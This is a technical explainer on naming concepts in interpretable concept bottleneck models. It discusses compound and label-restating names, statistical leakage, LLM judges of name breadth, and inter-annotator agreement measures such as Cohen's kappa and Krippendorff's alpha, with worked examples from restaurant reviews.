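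The meaning of a compound name also depends on whether it uses "or" or "and". Taken literally, "slow and rude service" describes only the 20 reviews that complain about both. Adding a property with "or" can only widen what a name covers, while "and" can only narrow it. But people often use "and" loosely when writing names, so "slow and rude service" may stand for complaints of either kind, and a comma is no clearer. A compound name with the right connective can be precise. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that "two or four or six" is not vague, although it leaves open which number is meant.

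Survey designers call a question double-barrelled if it asks about two things at once. "Are you satisfied with your pay and your hours?" has no good answer for someone with high pay and terrible hours. A concept that records both praise and criticism can have the same fault. Suppose its question is "How does the review describe the speed and courtesy of the service?" and the review describes quick but insulting waiters. The scorer may well answer "uncertain", which the OpenTable classifier counts as 0, so the model gets no information about the insults.

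A concept may have a simple name but a compound question. The question for "Menu Variety", for example, also covers originality. The split test should therefore cover the definition and the question as well as the name. In a model where the names are chosen first, the builder can split a compound concept in two, and the regression will fit a separate weight for each part.

Sometimes both halves of a compound name are needed, but a single broader name would cover them. "Bad service" covers slowness and rudeness, but also bringing the wrong dish. If the concept also fires on reviews that complain about wrong dishes, "bad service" is the better name. Otherwise, "slow or rude service" is more accurate, though less elegant.

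### When the concept itself is mixed

Some learned features respond to unrelated things. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for clothing and "Ernest". Each half of that name covers texts that the other half misses, and any single name broad enough for both would also cover almost everything else. "Clothing or Ernest" is therefore an accurate name, though the concept is awkward. Shortening it to "clothing" would be easier to read but would make the explanation wrong.

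Even a list stops being useful as a name when it covers more than two or three unrelated things. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) inspected 200 randomly chosen features from a sparse autoencoder trained on Google's Gemma 3 27B model. For 155 (78%), the texts with the strongest activations had no sufficiently coherent pattern. Of the remaining 45, the existing name was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22, so better naming could have helped with 11% of the whole sample. The sample comes from one layer of one model, and the proportions may be quite different elsewhere, but the result is a good reason to read the texts before spending time on the wording.

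If the texts don't belong together, the builder can leave the concept out, retrain the model to try to get cleaner features, or tell readers that the concept is mixed. A language model will usually write a smooth summary even of such texts, so a smooth name isn't evidence that the concept is coherent.

### Can a language model judge breadth?

LLM judges could check long lists of names much faster than people. There is little evidence on how well they do this, and the best comes from a study of taxonomies, in which broad names have narrower names beneath them.

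In *Security and Privacy Taxonomy Generation from Mobile App Reviews*, Fereidouni, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) used 601,257 app reviews to build a taxonomy that places specific names under broader ones. "Behavioral Tracking", for example, includes "Driving Behavior Tracking" and "Financial Transaction Tracking". OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each lower name was more specific than the name above it, and two people judged 100 of the same pairs. Kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.459 and 0.461 between GPT-4o and each person, and 0.351 between the two people.

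This doesn't show that GPT-4o judges breadth better than people do. The two people agreed on 66 pairs, and GPT-4o matched their answer on 56 of these (84.8%). They disagreed on the other 34, and because the answers were yes or no, GPT-4o had to agree with one of them each time. The reported percentages imply that it agreed with one person on 18 of these pairs and the other on 16, about what chance would give. With the same results on the disputed pairs, even a judge that matched the shared answer on only 51 of the 66 undisputed pairs would have agreed with each person more often than the two people agreed with each other.

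The 84.8% figure is more informative. GPT-4o contradicted both people on 10 of the 66 clear cases, so it is accurate enough for listing suspect names but not for deleting them automatically. Newer models may well do better on the clear cases. No model can agree with both people on the disputed cases, so it makes sense to define "more specific" more carefully.

GPT-4o also rated from 0 to 3 whether the names under the same heading were about equally specific. This is close to what someone building a concept list needs to know, because names as different in scope as "Food Quality" and "Complains about cold chips" fit poorly under one heading. The two human raters gave the same rating in only 35 of 100 cases. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.250 between them and 0.465 between GPT-4o and one of them. The human raters agreed too little for their ratings to provide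 much of a standard for testing GPT-4o.

Meng and colleagues used an LLM judge to select names for training data. The judge was given each name with up to twelve texts and scored the name's specificity from 1 to 5. The instructions for the final round reserve a 2 for "a vague umbrella label" and a 1 for an unrelated list or a label too broad to use. They also include a rule worth copying, that a comma-separated list can score well only if all its terms describe one property. The judge also checked whether the name matched each text, and in the first round matching one item on a list was enough. Without a separate specificity score, a name like "slow service, cold food, parking, birthdays" would do very well because many texts would match at least one item.

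The researchers inspected 50 of the names that the judge had accepted, together with their texts, and found them generally consistent. They did not report a similar check of rejected names, so the judge may have rejected some good ones. The scores also depend on which texts the judge is shown. A judge that is given only a list of names can't determine whether "bad service" is too broad for its concept.

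An easier check is to search the names for words that make almost any name broader. Fereidouni and colleagues used a model to name their categories and told it to avoid "issues", "problems", "concerns" and "practices" unless the category was that broad. "Service issues" would fail this check, and the builder could then look up which issues the reviews mention.

We can't predict how broad a name will be just from the method that produced it. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, found that the names of sparse autoencoder features were often generic and vaguer than those from a language-model agent that looked up similar passages. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found nearly the opposite when they looked for differences between collections of texts. Sparse autoencoders led to fine-grained names such as "asking clarifying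 question", while language models working alone produced broader ones such as "flawed reasoning". The tasks may explain the difference, because the agent described one passage at a time, whereas the language models in the other study had to summarize differences across whole collections, which invites broad names. Neither study reports a separate measurement of specificity, so both findings are the researchers' general impressions.

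### Names in a structured language

Boggust and colleagues tried to prevent some of these faults by replacing free text with a small formal language, which they call semantic regexes. Whoever writes a description has to choose how broadly each part of it applies:

| Element | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | "color" matches only "color" |
| Lexeme | Any form of a word | "color" also matches "colors" and "coloring" |
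| Field | Anything in a category | "color" matches "red" and "blue" |

Other elements restrict a description to a context such as politics, put parts in sequence, make a part optional, or join alternatives with a vertical bar. The description of a feature that responds to times such as "7 p.m." is "[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]". The bar makes compound descriptions easy to spot, and the choice between symbol, lexeme and field shows how broad the description is meant to be. The words inside the brackets are still ordinary English and can be ambiguous, as in "[:field hot food:]", which is no clearer than "hot food".

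GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of features from two language models, GPT-2 and Gemma 2, and then tested how well the descriptions predicted the features' behaviour. The structured descriptions did about as well as free text and were shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 55 and 139 for two free-text methods. When GPT-4o-mini described the same feature again from a different sample of texts, it produced an identical structured description 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for free text. Identical wording is a strict test, since two free-text descriptions can mean the same thing in different words.

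To test whether people understood the descriptions, the researchers recruited 24 AI experts from their own institution and chose 12 GPT-2 features that had accurate descriptions of both kinds. For each description, participants wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one similar phrase that shouldn't. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation of the fourth. This tests whether people know what a concept excludes, which a clarity rating can't show. On 9 of the 12 features, participants did at least as well with the structured descriptions as with the other kind. The study covered only a few features, and readers outside AI might find the notation harder.

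Some of the mistakes came from free-text descriptions that were too specific. One feature responded to forms of "expected to", but its description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction. A participant therefore assumed that a sentence about the meaning of "expected to" would not activate the feature, but the sentence activated it strongly. The extra detail was true of many examples, but the feature didn't depend on it. A concept name like "angry complaints about slow service" could mislead people in the same way if most complaints about slow service are angry but the concept responds only to the slowness.

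Descriptions could also be too short. The structured description of one feature was "days of the week", so many participants wrote single words such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The free-text description mentioned specific events, which led people to write longer phrases that worked better. Another feature responded to famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but its description, "musician", wrongly suggested that "guitarist" would also activate it. Adding an example and a near miss to the definition would prevent this kind of mistake: "names of famous musicians, such as Taylor Swift, but not words like 'guitarist'".

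## Finding names that restate the label

Suppose a model predicts three stars for a restaurant review "because Overall Customer Satisfaction was middling". A star rating is the diner's overall satisfaction expressed as a number, so the explanation mostly repeats the prediction. The name is clear and may fit its texts perfectly, but it is a label-restating name, which means that nobody can apply it to a text without already deciding the label. The reader doesn't learn whether the food, the wait or the bill was the problem. The good points are also weighed against the bad inside a single language model answer, rather than in the regression, where anyone can inspect the weights.

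Names that restate the label get onto the list because concepts are chosen by how much they improve predictions, which is bound to favour restatements. Ludan and colleagues trained their restaurant model five times and got mean squared errors (the average squared distance between predicted and actual stars) of 0.43, 0.48, 0.29, 0.36 and 0.48. The two best models both contained names that restate the label, such as "Dining Experience" and "Overall Restaurant Quality". With only five runs, this could be luck. Even if no other model had such names, these two would come out on top by chance one time in ten. The prompt that corrects faulty concepts doesn't remove restatements. One of its worked examples takes the concept "review sentiment" for product reviews, fixes two overlapping answers, and keeps the concept.

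### A fault in the name or in the scores

Researchers use "leakage" for two faults that need different repairs. Ludan and colleagues use it for concepts that amount to the labelling task itself, and found this fault in 15% of their concepts. In image classification it usually means statistical leakage, where the scores of a well-named concept carry information about the label that the name doesn't mention.

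Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, give the example of a model scoring whether a bird has a grey breast. A person would answer 0 for a bird without one, but a model that gives graded scores might answer 0.2 because the bird has a blue breast or a grey head. The final classifier can then use that 0.2 as a clue to the species. "Menu Variety" could have a similar problem. If a delighted review that never mentions the menu scores 0.2 and a furious one scores −0.2, the score reveals the diner's mood despite the concept's name.

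Leakage doesn't even need a meaningful name. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts of an image classifier with random strings such as "hboxpfschan", and then with terms from Roman law. The classifier still got over 85% of images right on a task with 100 classes. In models of this kind, one matrix turns the image's features x into concept scores and another turns the scores into labels:

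prediction = W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x

The two matrices multiply into one, so training can find a good classifier whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step between the features and the scores to prevent this. The restaurant model doesn't have this particular problem, because GPT-4 reads each concept's question and answers it separately.

Feng and colleagues mostly use yes-or-no answers, which leave less room for hidden clues, but such answers can leak too. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined models trained on a popular collection of bird photographs. The usual training data gives every photograph of a species the same concept values, even when the wing or tail is out of sight. The equivalent for restaurants would be to mark every five-star review as praising the menu. A model trained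 on the bird data can therefore match every concept value by recognising the species and giving that species' values. Some of the audited models did judge wings and tails from the bird's head.

Renaming doesn't fix a label-restating concept or a leaking one. A builder should drop a concept that restates the label or split it into parts, but can keep a leaking concept's name and repair the scorer.

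### Searching for the label's words

The easiest test is to search the names for the words of the label. LaBo, the image classifier whose phrases crowd workers tested, uses two such rules. If a phrase contains a class name, LaBo replaces that name with a more general word, so "leaves of the orange dahlia" becomes "leaves of the flower". If a phrase contains all the words of a class name in a different order, LaBo deletes the phrase, as with "a cake made of carrot" for carrot cake. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) describes a filter that discards any concept containing a class name, regardless of capitalization.

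A plain search for the label's text wrongly flags some names. In a news classifier with the label "Sports", it would discard "how a company transports goods", because "transports" contains "sports". A more serious problem is that it misses restatements that use different words. "Overall Customer Satisfaction" restates a star rating but shares no word with "1 star" or "5 stars". Similarly, one concept accepted into Ludan and colleagues' fake-news model was "Misleading Information", defined as statements that are false or misleading. Deciding whether that applies to a story is almost the same as deciding whether the story is fake, but the name contains neither "fake" nor "real".

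Names that negate the label also go undetected. "Disappointed diners" restates a satisfaction rating as fully as "satisfied diners" does, because the regression can give it a negative weight.

A builder can instead try to prevent restatements when a language model proposes the concepts. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, tell the model not to include class names directly, which still permits synonyms. Feng and colleagues suggest hiding what the label means and asking for concepts that predict "some label Y". They did this with bird species to test their method where the language model had little prior knowledge. It would probably help less with restaurant reviews, because a language model shown praise with high values of Y and complaints with low ones can easily propose "Is the reviewer happy?"

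### Measuring similarity to the label

Embedding models catch some of the synonyms. They turn a phrase into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that phrases with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, combined the similarities from two embedding models and deleted every concept that scored above 0.85 with any class name. They wanted to avoid explanations like "this is a cat because it is a cat".

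For a task with ten classes of animals and vehicles, the filter removed ten of the 174 concepts that reached it. It removed "car" for matching the class "automobile", a match that a word search would miss. But it also removed "animal" for being too close to "dog", although "animal" applies equally to the cats, deer and horses in the collection. It also removed "truck driver", which names something one might see near a truck.

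Without this filter, accuracy rose only from 86.26% to 86.74% on that task and from 71.89% to 71.93% on a task with 1,000 classes. The explanations got much worse, which would have been hard to notice from accuracy alone. When the researchers turned off all their filters, the three concepts with the largest weights for "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car". With the filters on, the concepts with the largest weights were four wheels and a steering wheel.

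Researchers have not agreed on a threshold. Oikarinen and colleagues chose theirs mainly by trial and error. *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) reuses 0.85. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) sets 0.9 but uses a different embedding model, so its threshold may be stricter or looser than 0.85 is with the original model. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats the filter as optional. *CEIR* (2023), a method for representing images through concepts, keeps class-related concepts to make the representation fuller.

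For star ratings, comparing names with "4 stars" is nearly useless, because the phrase doesn't mention restaurants or satisfaction. Comparing them with several descriptions of the label, such as "how happy the diner was overall" and "general opinion of the restaurant", works better. Even then, similarity measures how related two phrases are, not whether one determines the other. "Food Quality" may well score high against "general opinion of the restaurant", although it is exactly the kind of concept the model needs. The filter is therefore best used to rank names so that someone can review the most suspicious ones first.

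### Asking whether the label has to be decided first

A person or an LLM judge then has to consider what each name means and answer the question, "Could you decide whether this name applies without first deciding the label?" The judge needs the concept's definition and question as well as its name. For example, "Dining Experience" could refer to the room and the music, but it restates the label if the concept's question asks how the evening went overall.

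People may judge too quickly whether a concept name restates the label, so it helps to ask them for an ordinary review in which the concept and the label disagree. This is easy for "Food Quality": "The lamb was excellent, but the waiter was rude. Two stars." For "Overall Customer Satisfaction", they would have to write something like "I was delighted with everything. One star", which looks like a mistaken rating. It also helps to ask which parts of a review someone would have to read to judge the concept. For "Menu Variety", these are the remarks about the menu, while for overall satisfaction they are everything that the rating takes into account.

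The difficulty rating that Ludan and colleagues used is an easy way to get an extra warning sign that a name restates the label. Such a name should be about as hard to judge as the label itself, though an unrelated question can be equally hard.

An LLM judge can check a long list of names this way, but it needs a test first. The builder can give it a dozen obvious restatements of the label, some paraphrased and some negated, mixed with a dozen sound names, and count its mistakes.

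Some useless names pass even a careful check. "States the number of stars" passes because a reader can apply it by looking for a phrase like "I'm taking off a star", without judging the restaurant. But a model that relies on it is copying the answer from the review. The check also can't detect statistical leakage, because it covers only the name's meaning, not the scores.

### Predicting the label from one concept

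The most expensive of these checks needs scored and labelled texts. The builder trains a classifier on one concept's scores, tests it on new texts, and compares its accuracy with that of the full model. Imagine 1,000 reviews of a meal-delivery service, half positive and half negative. One concept gives these results:

| | Positive label | Negative label |
|---|---|---|
| Concept applies | 440 | 60 |
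| Concept doesn't apply | 60 | 440 |

Predicting "positive" whenever the concept applies classifies 880 reviews correctly, or 88%. The full set of concepts reaches 90%, so the other concepts together add two percentage points.

If the concept is "Overall Satisfaction", there is little to explain, because the name restates the label. If it is "Arrived on Time", the same table is a discovery, because it suggests that customers care more about punctuality than about anything else on the list. The numbers are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at what the names mean. A reader can judge from a single sentence whether the food arrived on time, and food that arrives on time may still be bad, so "Arrived on Time" should be kept and "Overall Satisfaction" removed.

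Removing the concept and retraining also can't show whether the concept restates the label or describes a real cause. If accuracy falls only to 87%, the other concepts may carry the same information. If it falls to 60%, the concept carried information that the others lack. Either result could occur with a restated label or a real cause, so high accuracy from one concept is a reason to reread its entry but doesn't justify deleting it.

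A restated label can also do badly on this test. "Delighted with everything" more or less restates the five-star class. Suppose it identifies that class perfectly, and the five classes are equally common. A classifier that uses only this concept gets the five-star reviews right and has to guess among the other four classes, so its accuracy is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4

or 40%, which doesn't look alarming. Checking each class separately would reveal the problem. Poor scoring can hide a restatement too. "Misleading Information" might predict fake news badly because the scorer has no way to check the facts, but the name would be just as close to the label.

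The test is more decisive when a concept with a narrow name does too well. Suppose that "Menu Variety" alone gives 88% accuracy on a balanced set of positive and negative reviews, but only 30% of the reviews mention the menu. Even if those remarks predicted the label perfectly, and the remaining reviews were evenly split, an honest scorer could reach only

0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 50% = 65%

The other 23 points must come from something that the name doesn't mention.

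### Measuring statistical leakage

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage for a whole model in the same way, as

Λ = max(A − A*, 0)

where A is the model's accuracy and A* is the best accuracy that anyone could get from the true concept values. Saralajew and colleagues estimated A* for the bird photographs by training several classifiers on people's annotations of each picture. The best one named the species correctly 37.5% of the time, while widely used concept models report more than 70%. The gap probably overstates the leakage, because only one person annotated each picture and made some mistakes, and because an image can show shades of a property that a yes or no leaves out. But much of it does seem to come from outside the concepts. When the researchers had the model compute its features from small patches of the image instead of the whole bird, the accuracy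 that a classifier could recover from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%.

In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) developed a measure that covers groups of concepts as well as the full set. They sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest. They then train one simple classifier on the true value of the first concept and another on the model's score for it, and compare how well the two predict the label. They repeat this with the first two concepts, the first three, and so on. The weakest concepts should contain little information about the label, so if the model's scores for them predict it well, the scores must contain extra information.

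For the first ℓ of k concepts, let Tℓ be the result with true values and Pℓ the result with the model's scores. Both are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and balance missed cases against false alarms. The measure is

LEAK = Σ max(Pℓ − Tℓ, 0) / Σ (1 − Tℓ)

with both sums running from ℓ = 1 to k. It is the share of the possible improvement over the true values that the model's scores achieve. Suppose there are three concepts, the true values give 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90, and the model's scores give 0.70, 0.75 and 0.88. The gaps are 0.20, 0.15 and −0.02, and the last counts as zero. LEAK is then 0.35 / 1.00 = 0.35.

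The researchers tested five kinds of image classifier on three tasks: finding a red pill-shaped object in computer-generated scenes (Shapes3D), predicting whether a celebrity is male or female (CelebA), and naming bird species (CUB).

| Source of the concept scores | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human annotations | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Training on yes-or-no answers from a vision-language model | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
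| LaBo | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Oikarinen and colleagues' method | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Training on an object detector's annotations | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Leakage varied widely between tasks, and human annotations did not prevent it. Leakage can be low because a model's scores contain little information of any kind. The model with a leakage of 0.06 on Shapes3D, for example, predicted the label hardly better than chance.

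The low values for birds seem to contradict Saralajew and colleagues, probably because the two studies used different "true" values. Debole and colleagues used 112 concepts, the same number as the standard version of the data, which gives all birds of a species the same values. Those values already identify the species, so the model's scores can do little better. Saralajew and colleagues used annotations of what people saw in each picture.

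Using LEAK on text therefore requires people to annotate every concept on a few hundred texts, based on each text's content and without seeing the label. LEAK can also miss concepts that restate the label. If "Overall Restaurant Quality" is on the list and the scorer applies it correctly, the true values predict the stars as well as the model's scores do, so the gap is zero. A list made up entirely of restated labels could get a perfect LEAK of 0.

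Researchers disagree about how much leakage matters. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some of it may be necessary when the label depends on things that no concept in the list covers. That is a fair defence of the model's accuracy, but leakage still misleads someone who reads "Menu Variety" in an explanation and takes it to be about the menu. Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* points out that accuracy can fall when a person replaces a leaking score with the right one, because the classifier has learned to rely on the extra information.

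### Names that come close to the label

In sentiment and topic tasks, good concepts are close in meaning to the label. Food and service are much of what a diner rates, and a news story belongs under "Sports" because it reports on matches, players and transfers. A rule against any overlap in meaning would remove the best concepts. The names below differ in how much of the label someone has to decide before applying them.

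| Label | Clearly evidence | Part of the label | Restates the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star rating | "Says the food was cold" | "Food Quality" | "Overall Customer Satisfaction" |
| Sports news | "Reports a final score" | "Discusses an athlete's career" | "Is about athletics" |

A name that covers part of the label is still useful, because the regression has to combine it with other parts and readers can see how much each part contributes.

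"Customer Recommendation" is a harder case because whether it restates the label depends on how the question is worded. It was one of the two most important concepts in Ludan and colleagues' restaurant model, and the error in their model of Yelp reviews dropped sharply when it was added. A scorer asked whether the reviewer would recommend the restaurant has to form an overall opinion, which is nearly the star rating. It is better to ask whether the reviewer says they recommend it, because the scorer then only has to find a statement, though the answer still tells a restaurant owner little about what to improve.

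Concept names that nearly restate the label may also inflate these models' accuracy. On three sentiment tasks, Ludan and colleagues' models averaged 89.6% accuracy, against 90.0% for a version of GPT-3.5 trained on the same kind of task. On six other tasks, including topics and fake news, they averaged 74.5% against 82.3%. The researchers suggest that the gap is smaller for sentiment because sentiment is easier to break into independent parts. Another possible reason is that some sentiment concepts nearly restate the label. Retraining the model without the disputed names would show how much of its accuracy depends on them, and a builder who keeps such names should report accuracy with and without them.

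## Measuring agreement between annotators who apply a name

People can disagree about which texts a name such as "Good Value" describes, even when the name seems clear to all of them. Researchers measure how often this happens by having several people apply the name to the same texts and comparing their answers.

### Setting up the test

The organiser first settles the name and its definition, and changes neither until all the annotators have answered. If readers of the explanations will see only the name, some annotators should see only the name too.

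If 2% of reviews complain about slow service, a random sample of a hundred will contain about two complaints, and the result will depend on a few answers. A better sample combines reviews on which the concept fires, reviews that contain words like "slow" or "wait", and random reviews. They should be shuffled, with the source of each hidden from the annotators. The reviews with related words are likely to include near misses, such as praise for slow-cooked lamb. This mixed sample doesn't represent the collection, so measuring how the name performs there requires a random sample as well.

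At least two people judge every text independently. A third helps, because when only two people disagree, it is impossible to tell which of them is the outlier. They shouldn't discuss difficult texts while judging. If they decide together that a late bill counts as slow service, their agreement will rise, but the rule will be unwritten, and neither the model's scorer nor its readers will know about it. The organiser then calculates the agreement and reads the texts on which people disagreed. The reading usually takes longer and is more useful, since the agreement figure doesn't show what to rewrite.

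### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of texts on which two people gave the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it makes names that rarely apply look better than they are. For example, two people who say "no" to every review without reading any agree 100% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement. The other term, pₑ, is the agreement we would expect if both people kept their own numbers of yeses and noes but scattered them over the texts at random. If one person says yes to a share a of the texts and the other to a share b, then

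pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for what chance would give, and negative for anything worse than that.

Suppose Anna and Ben apply two names to 100 reviews each time. One name seldom applies:

| "Complains about slow service" | Ben: yes | Ben: no |
|---|---|---|
| Anna: yes | 8 | 5 |
| Anna: no | 5 | 82 |

The other applies to about half of the reviews:

| "Praises the food" | Ben: yes | Ben: no |
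|---|---|---|
| Anna: yes | 45 | 5 |
| Anna: no | 5 | 45 |

They agree on 90 reviews in both cases. For slow service, each says yes to 13%, so pₑ = 0.13² + 0.87² = 0.774 and

κ = (0.90 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) = 0.56

For the food, each says yes to half, so pₑ = 0.5 and κ = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.80.

The lower figure reflects a real difference. When Anna says that a review complains about slow service, Ben agrees 62% of the time (8 out of 13), compared with 90% when she says that a review praises the food. Most of their agreement about slow service comes from reviews that obviously have nothing to do with it.

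### When nearly every answer is the same

Kappa can be zero even when raters almost always agree. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), a review of AI models for satellite images and other geographic data, two raters gave the same score to 13 of 14 models on one attribute, but kappa was 0.00. This happens when one rater gives everything the same score. If one rater gives that score to all 14 models (a = 1) and the other gives it to 13 (b = 13/14), the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 13/14, the same as the observed agreement.

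In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), by contrast, annotators decided whether newspaper articles were about uncertainty over economic policy. One pair agreed on 92.5% of 40 articles, almost exactly the same percentage, but their kappa was 0.83. About 61% of the articles in the study's agreement test were about such uncertainty, so both answers were common.

Kappa can be negative even when most ratings match. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 for one set of ratings, although 78.6% of them matched exactly and none differed by more than a point.

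Many researchers call this the kappa paradox and use other measures. *RupeeBias* (2026), which tests language models' economic advice for Indian users, reports PABAK instead of kappa. PABAK is a version of kappa adjusted for prevalence and bias, and for yes-or-no answers it equals 2pₒ − 1. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media, reports Gwet's AC₁ alongside kappa and percent agreement. AC₁ has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of yes answers.

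These measures can be too kind to a concept name. In all three cases below, two people agree on 90 of 100 texts and split their ten disagreements evenly:

| Both say yes | Both say no | Kappa | PABAK | AC₁ | One person's yes that the other shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 8 | 82 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 62% |
| 0 | 90 | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0% |

In the last row, each person says yes to five texts, but they never pick the same one. The name is useless, yet PABAK doesn't change and AC₁ is at its highest. High overall agreement was what mattered in *RupeeBias*, where people checked translations and found nearly all of them acceptable. But a concept name is meant to pick out the texts it applies to. Kappa is a better measure of this, and the last column of the table is worth reporting beside it.

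Kappa is unstable when a name rarely applies. Suppose two annotators label 100 texts. Both say yes to one text and no to 97, and each says yes to one text that the other marks no. Kappa is 0.49. If one annotator changes a no to a yes on one of the two disputed texts, kappa rises to 0.80.

Kappa also depends on how often the name applies, even if the annotators are equally good. Two annotators who are each right 95% of the time, whether or not the name applies, and who make their mistakes independently, agree on 90.5% of texts. Their kappa is 0.81 if the name applies to half of the texts, but 0.25 if it applies to 2%, because each annotator then correctly says yes to about two texts in every hundred and wrongly says yes to about five.

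Fixed pass marks for kappa are therefore risky. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook on AI agents, gives the usual marks of above 0.6 for acceptable agreement and above 0.8 for strong agreement. With these marks, the two imaginary annotators would pass or fail depending only on the sample. Kappas for different names are comparable when the names apply to similar shares of the texts, so the share of yes answers belongs in every report.

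A small sample also makes kappa more uncertain. Another pair in the Polish study agreed on 75% of their 40 articles and had a kappa of 0.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.73. That range runs from little better than chance to quite good agreement.

### When to use Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is how much annotators disagree about the same text. Dₑ is how much they would disagree if we pooled all their answers and reassigned them at random. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. For Anna and Ben's two tables, alpha is 0.56 and 0.80, the same as kappa to two decimal places.

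The choice between such measures often makes no practical difference. *MentalMARBERT* (2026), which detects signs of mental disorders in Arabic text, reports 0.733 on the same data for both alpha and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Kappa is enough when two people have answered yes or no for every text, but alpha is more convenient with a larger group, especially when some people have skipped some texts.

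Alpha can also account for how far apart two answers are. If "Menu Variety" is scored −1, 0 or +1, a suitable version of alpha treats a disagreement between −1 and +1 as worse than one between 0 and +1. Weighted kappa does the same for two people. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, every disagreement about how easily people can get and run the models was one step on the scale. The weighted kappa was 0.912, and the plain kappa, which treats all disagreements alike, was lower.

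Distances only make sense if the answers have an order. If annotators label what a review says about the menu as "good", "bad", "mixed or unclear" or "nothing", the version without distances is the right one, because a review that never mentions the menu isn't halfway between praise and criticism.

### Fourteen names, three people

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) provides evidence on how well people agree when given a name and a short definition. The three authors, all PhD students, took one concept from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts for each concept. They each judged every text independently, without training or discussion. Few of the original studies had published their instructions, so the authors wrote new ones from the articles with the help of GPT-5.5. Most of the definitions are about ten words long, so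 they resemble the entries in a concept list.

Alpha ranged from 0.87 to slightly below zero, and for half of the names it was under 0.4. Some of the results:

| Name | Average agreement between two people | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 98.7% | 0.87 |
| Fiscal policy | 88.0% | 0.73 |
| Climate security | 87.3% | 0.43 |
| Commercial issues | 90.0% | 0.37 |
| Smoking ban enforcement | 70.0% | 0.22 |
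| Emotive rhetoric | 53.3% | −0.02 |

"Commercial issues" had higher percent agreement than "Fiscal policy" but half the alpha. It was one of four names that each applied to fewer than 14% of their texts. All four had agreement above 85% but an alpha below 0.45. With so few positives in 100 texts, changing a few answers could have changed these alphas a lot.

Three educated people agreed about "Emotive rhetoric" barely more often than they would have by chance, and rarity doesn't explain the low agreement. "Emotive rhetoric" is defined as language that produces an emotional response beyond the literal policy content, so annotators have to guess how a speech would affect somebody. For "Negative campaigning", annotators only have to judge whether a message criticises the opponent. The wording of the definitions probably isn't the only reason for the gap in agreement, because the campaign messages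 had at most 140 characters and the speeches came from parliamentary debates.

The authors acknowledge that a trained team would probably get higher figures than these. But these may be more realistic for a concept list, because nobody trains the people who read a model's explanations.

### "Ambition" and "envy"

The four annotators in *What are They Thinking?* agreed much more closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75 for both "ambition" and "envy". They had worked on the definitions first. They wrote a draft, had a language model produce examples without seeing the draft, and then each labelled the examples using both the draft and their own intuition. They added anything they had relied on that the draft didn't mention, and removed whatever proved irrelevant. After two or three rounds, they defined ambition as a character's desire to achieve a goal, higher status or result through effort,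 skill or courage.

This is a good way to write a definition, but several things made the task easier than applying a name to restaurant reviews. A language model wrote each text either to show the concept or to be unrelated to it. The instructions for the unrelated texts ruled out even the opposite of the concept, which removed many near misses. Aiming for equal numbers of both kinds also avoided the problem with rare names. The annotators had helped write the definitions, so they may have shared an understanding that the wording doesn't convey.

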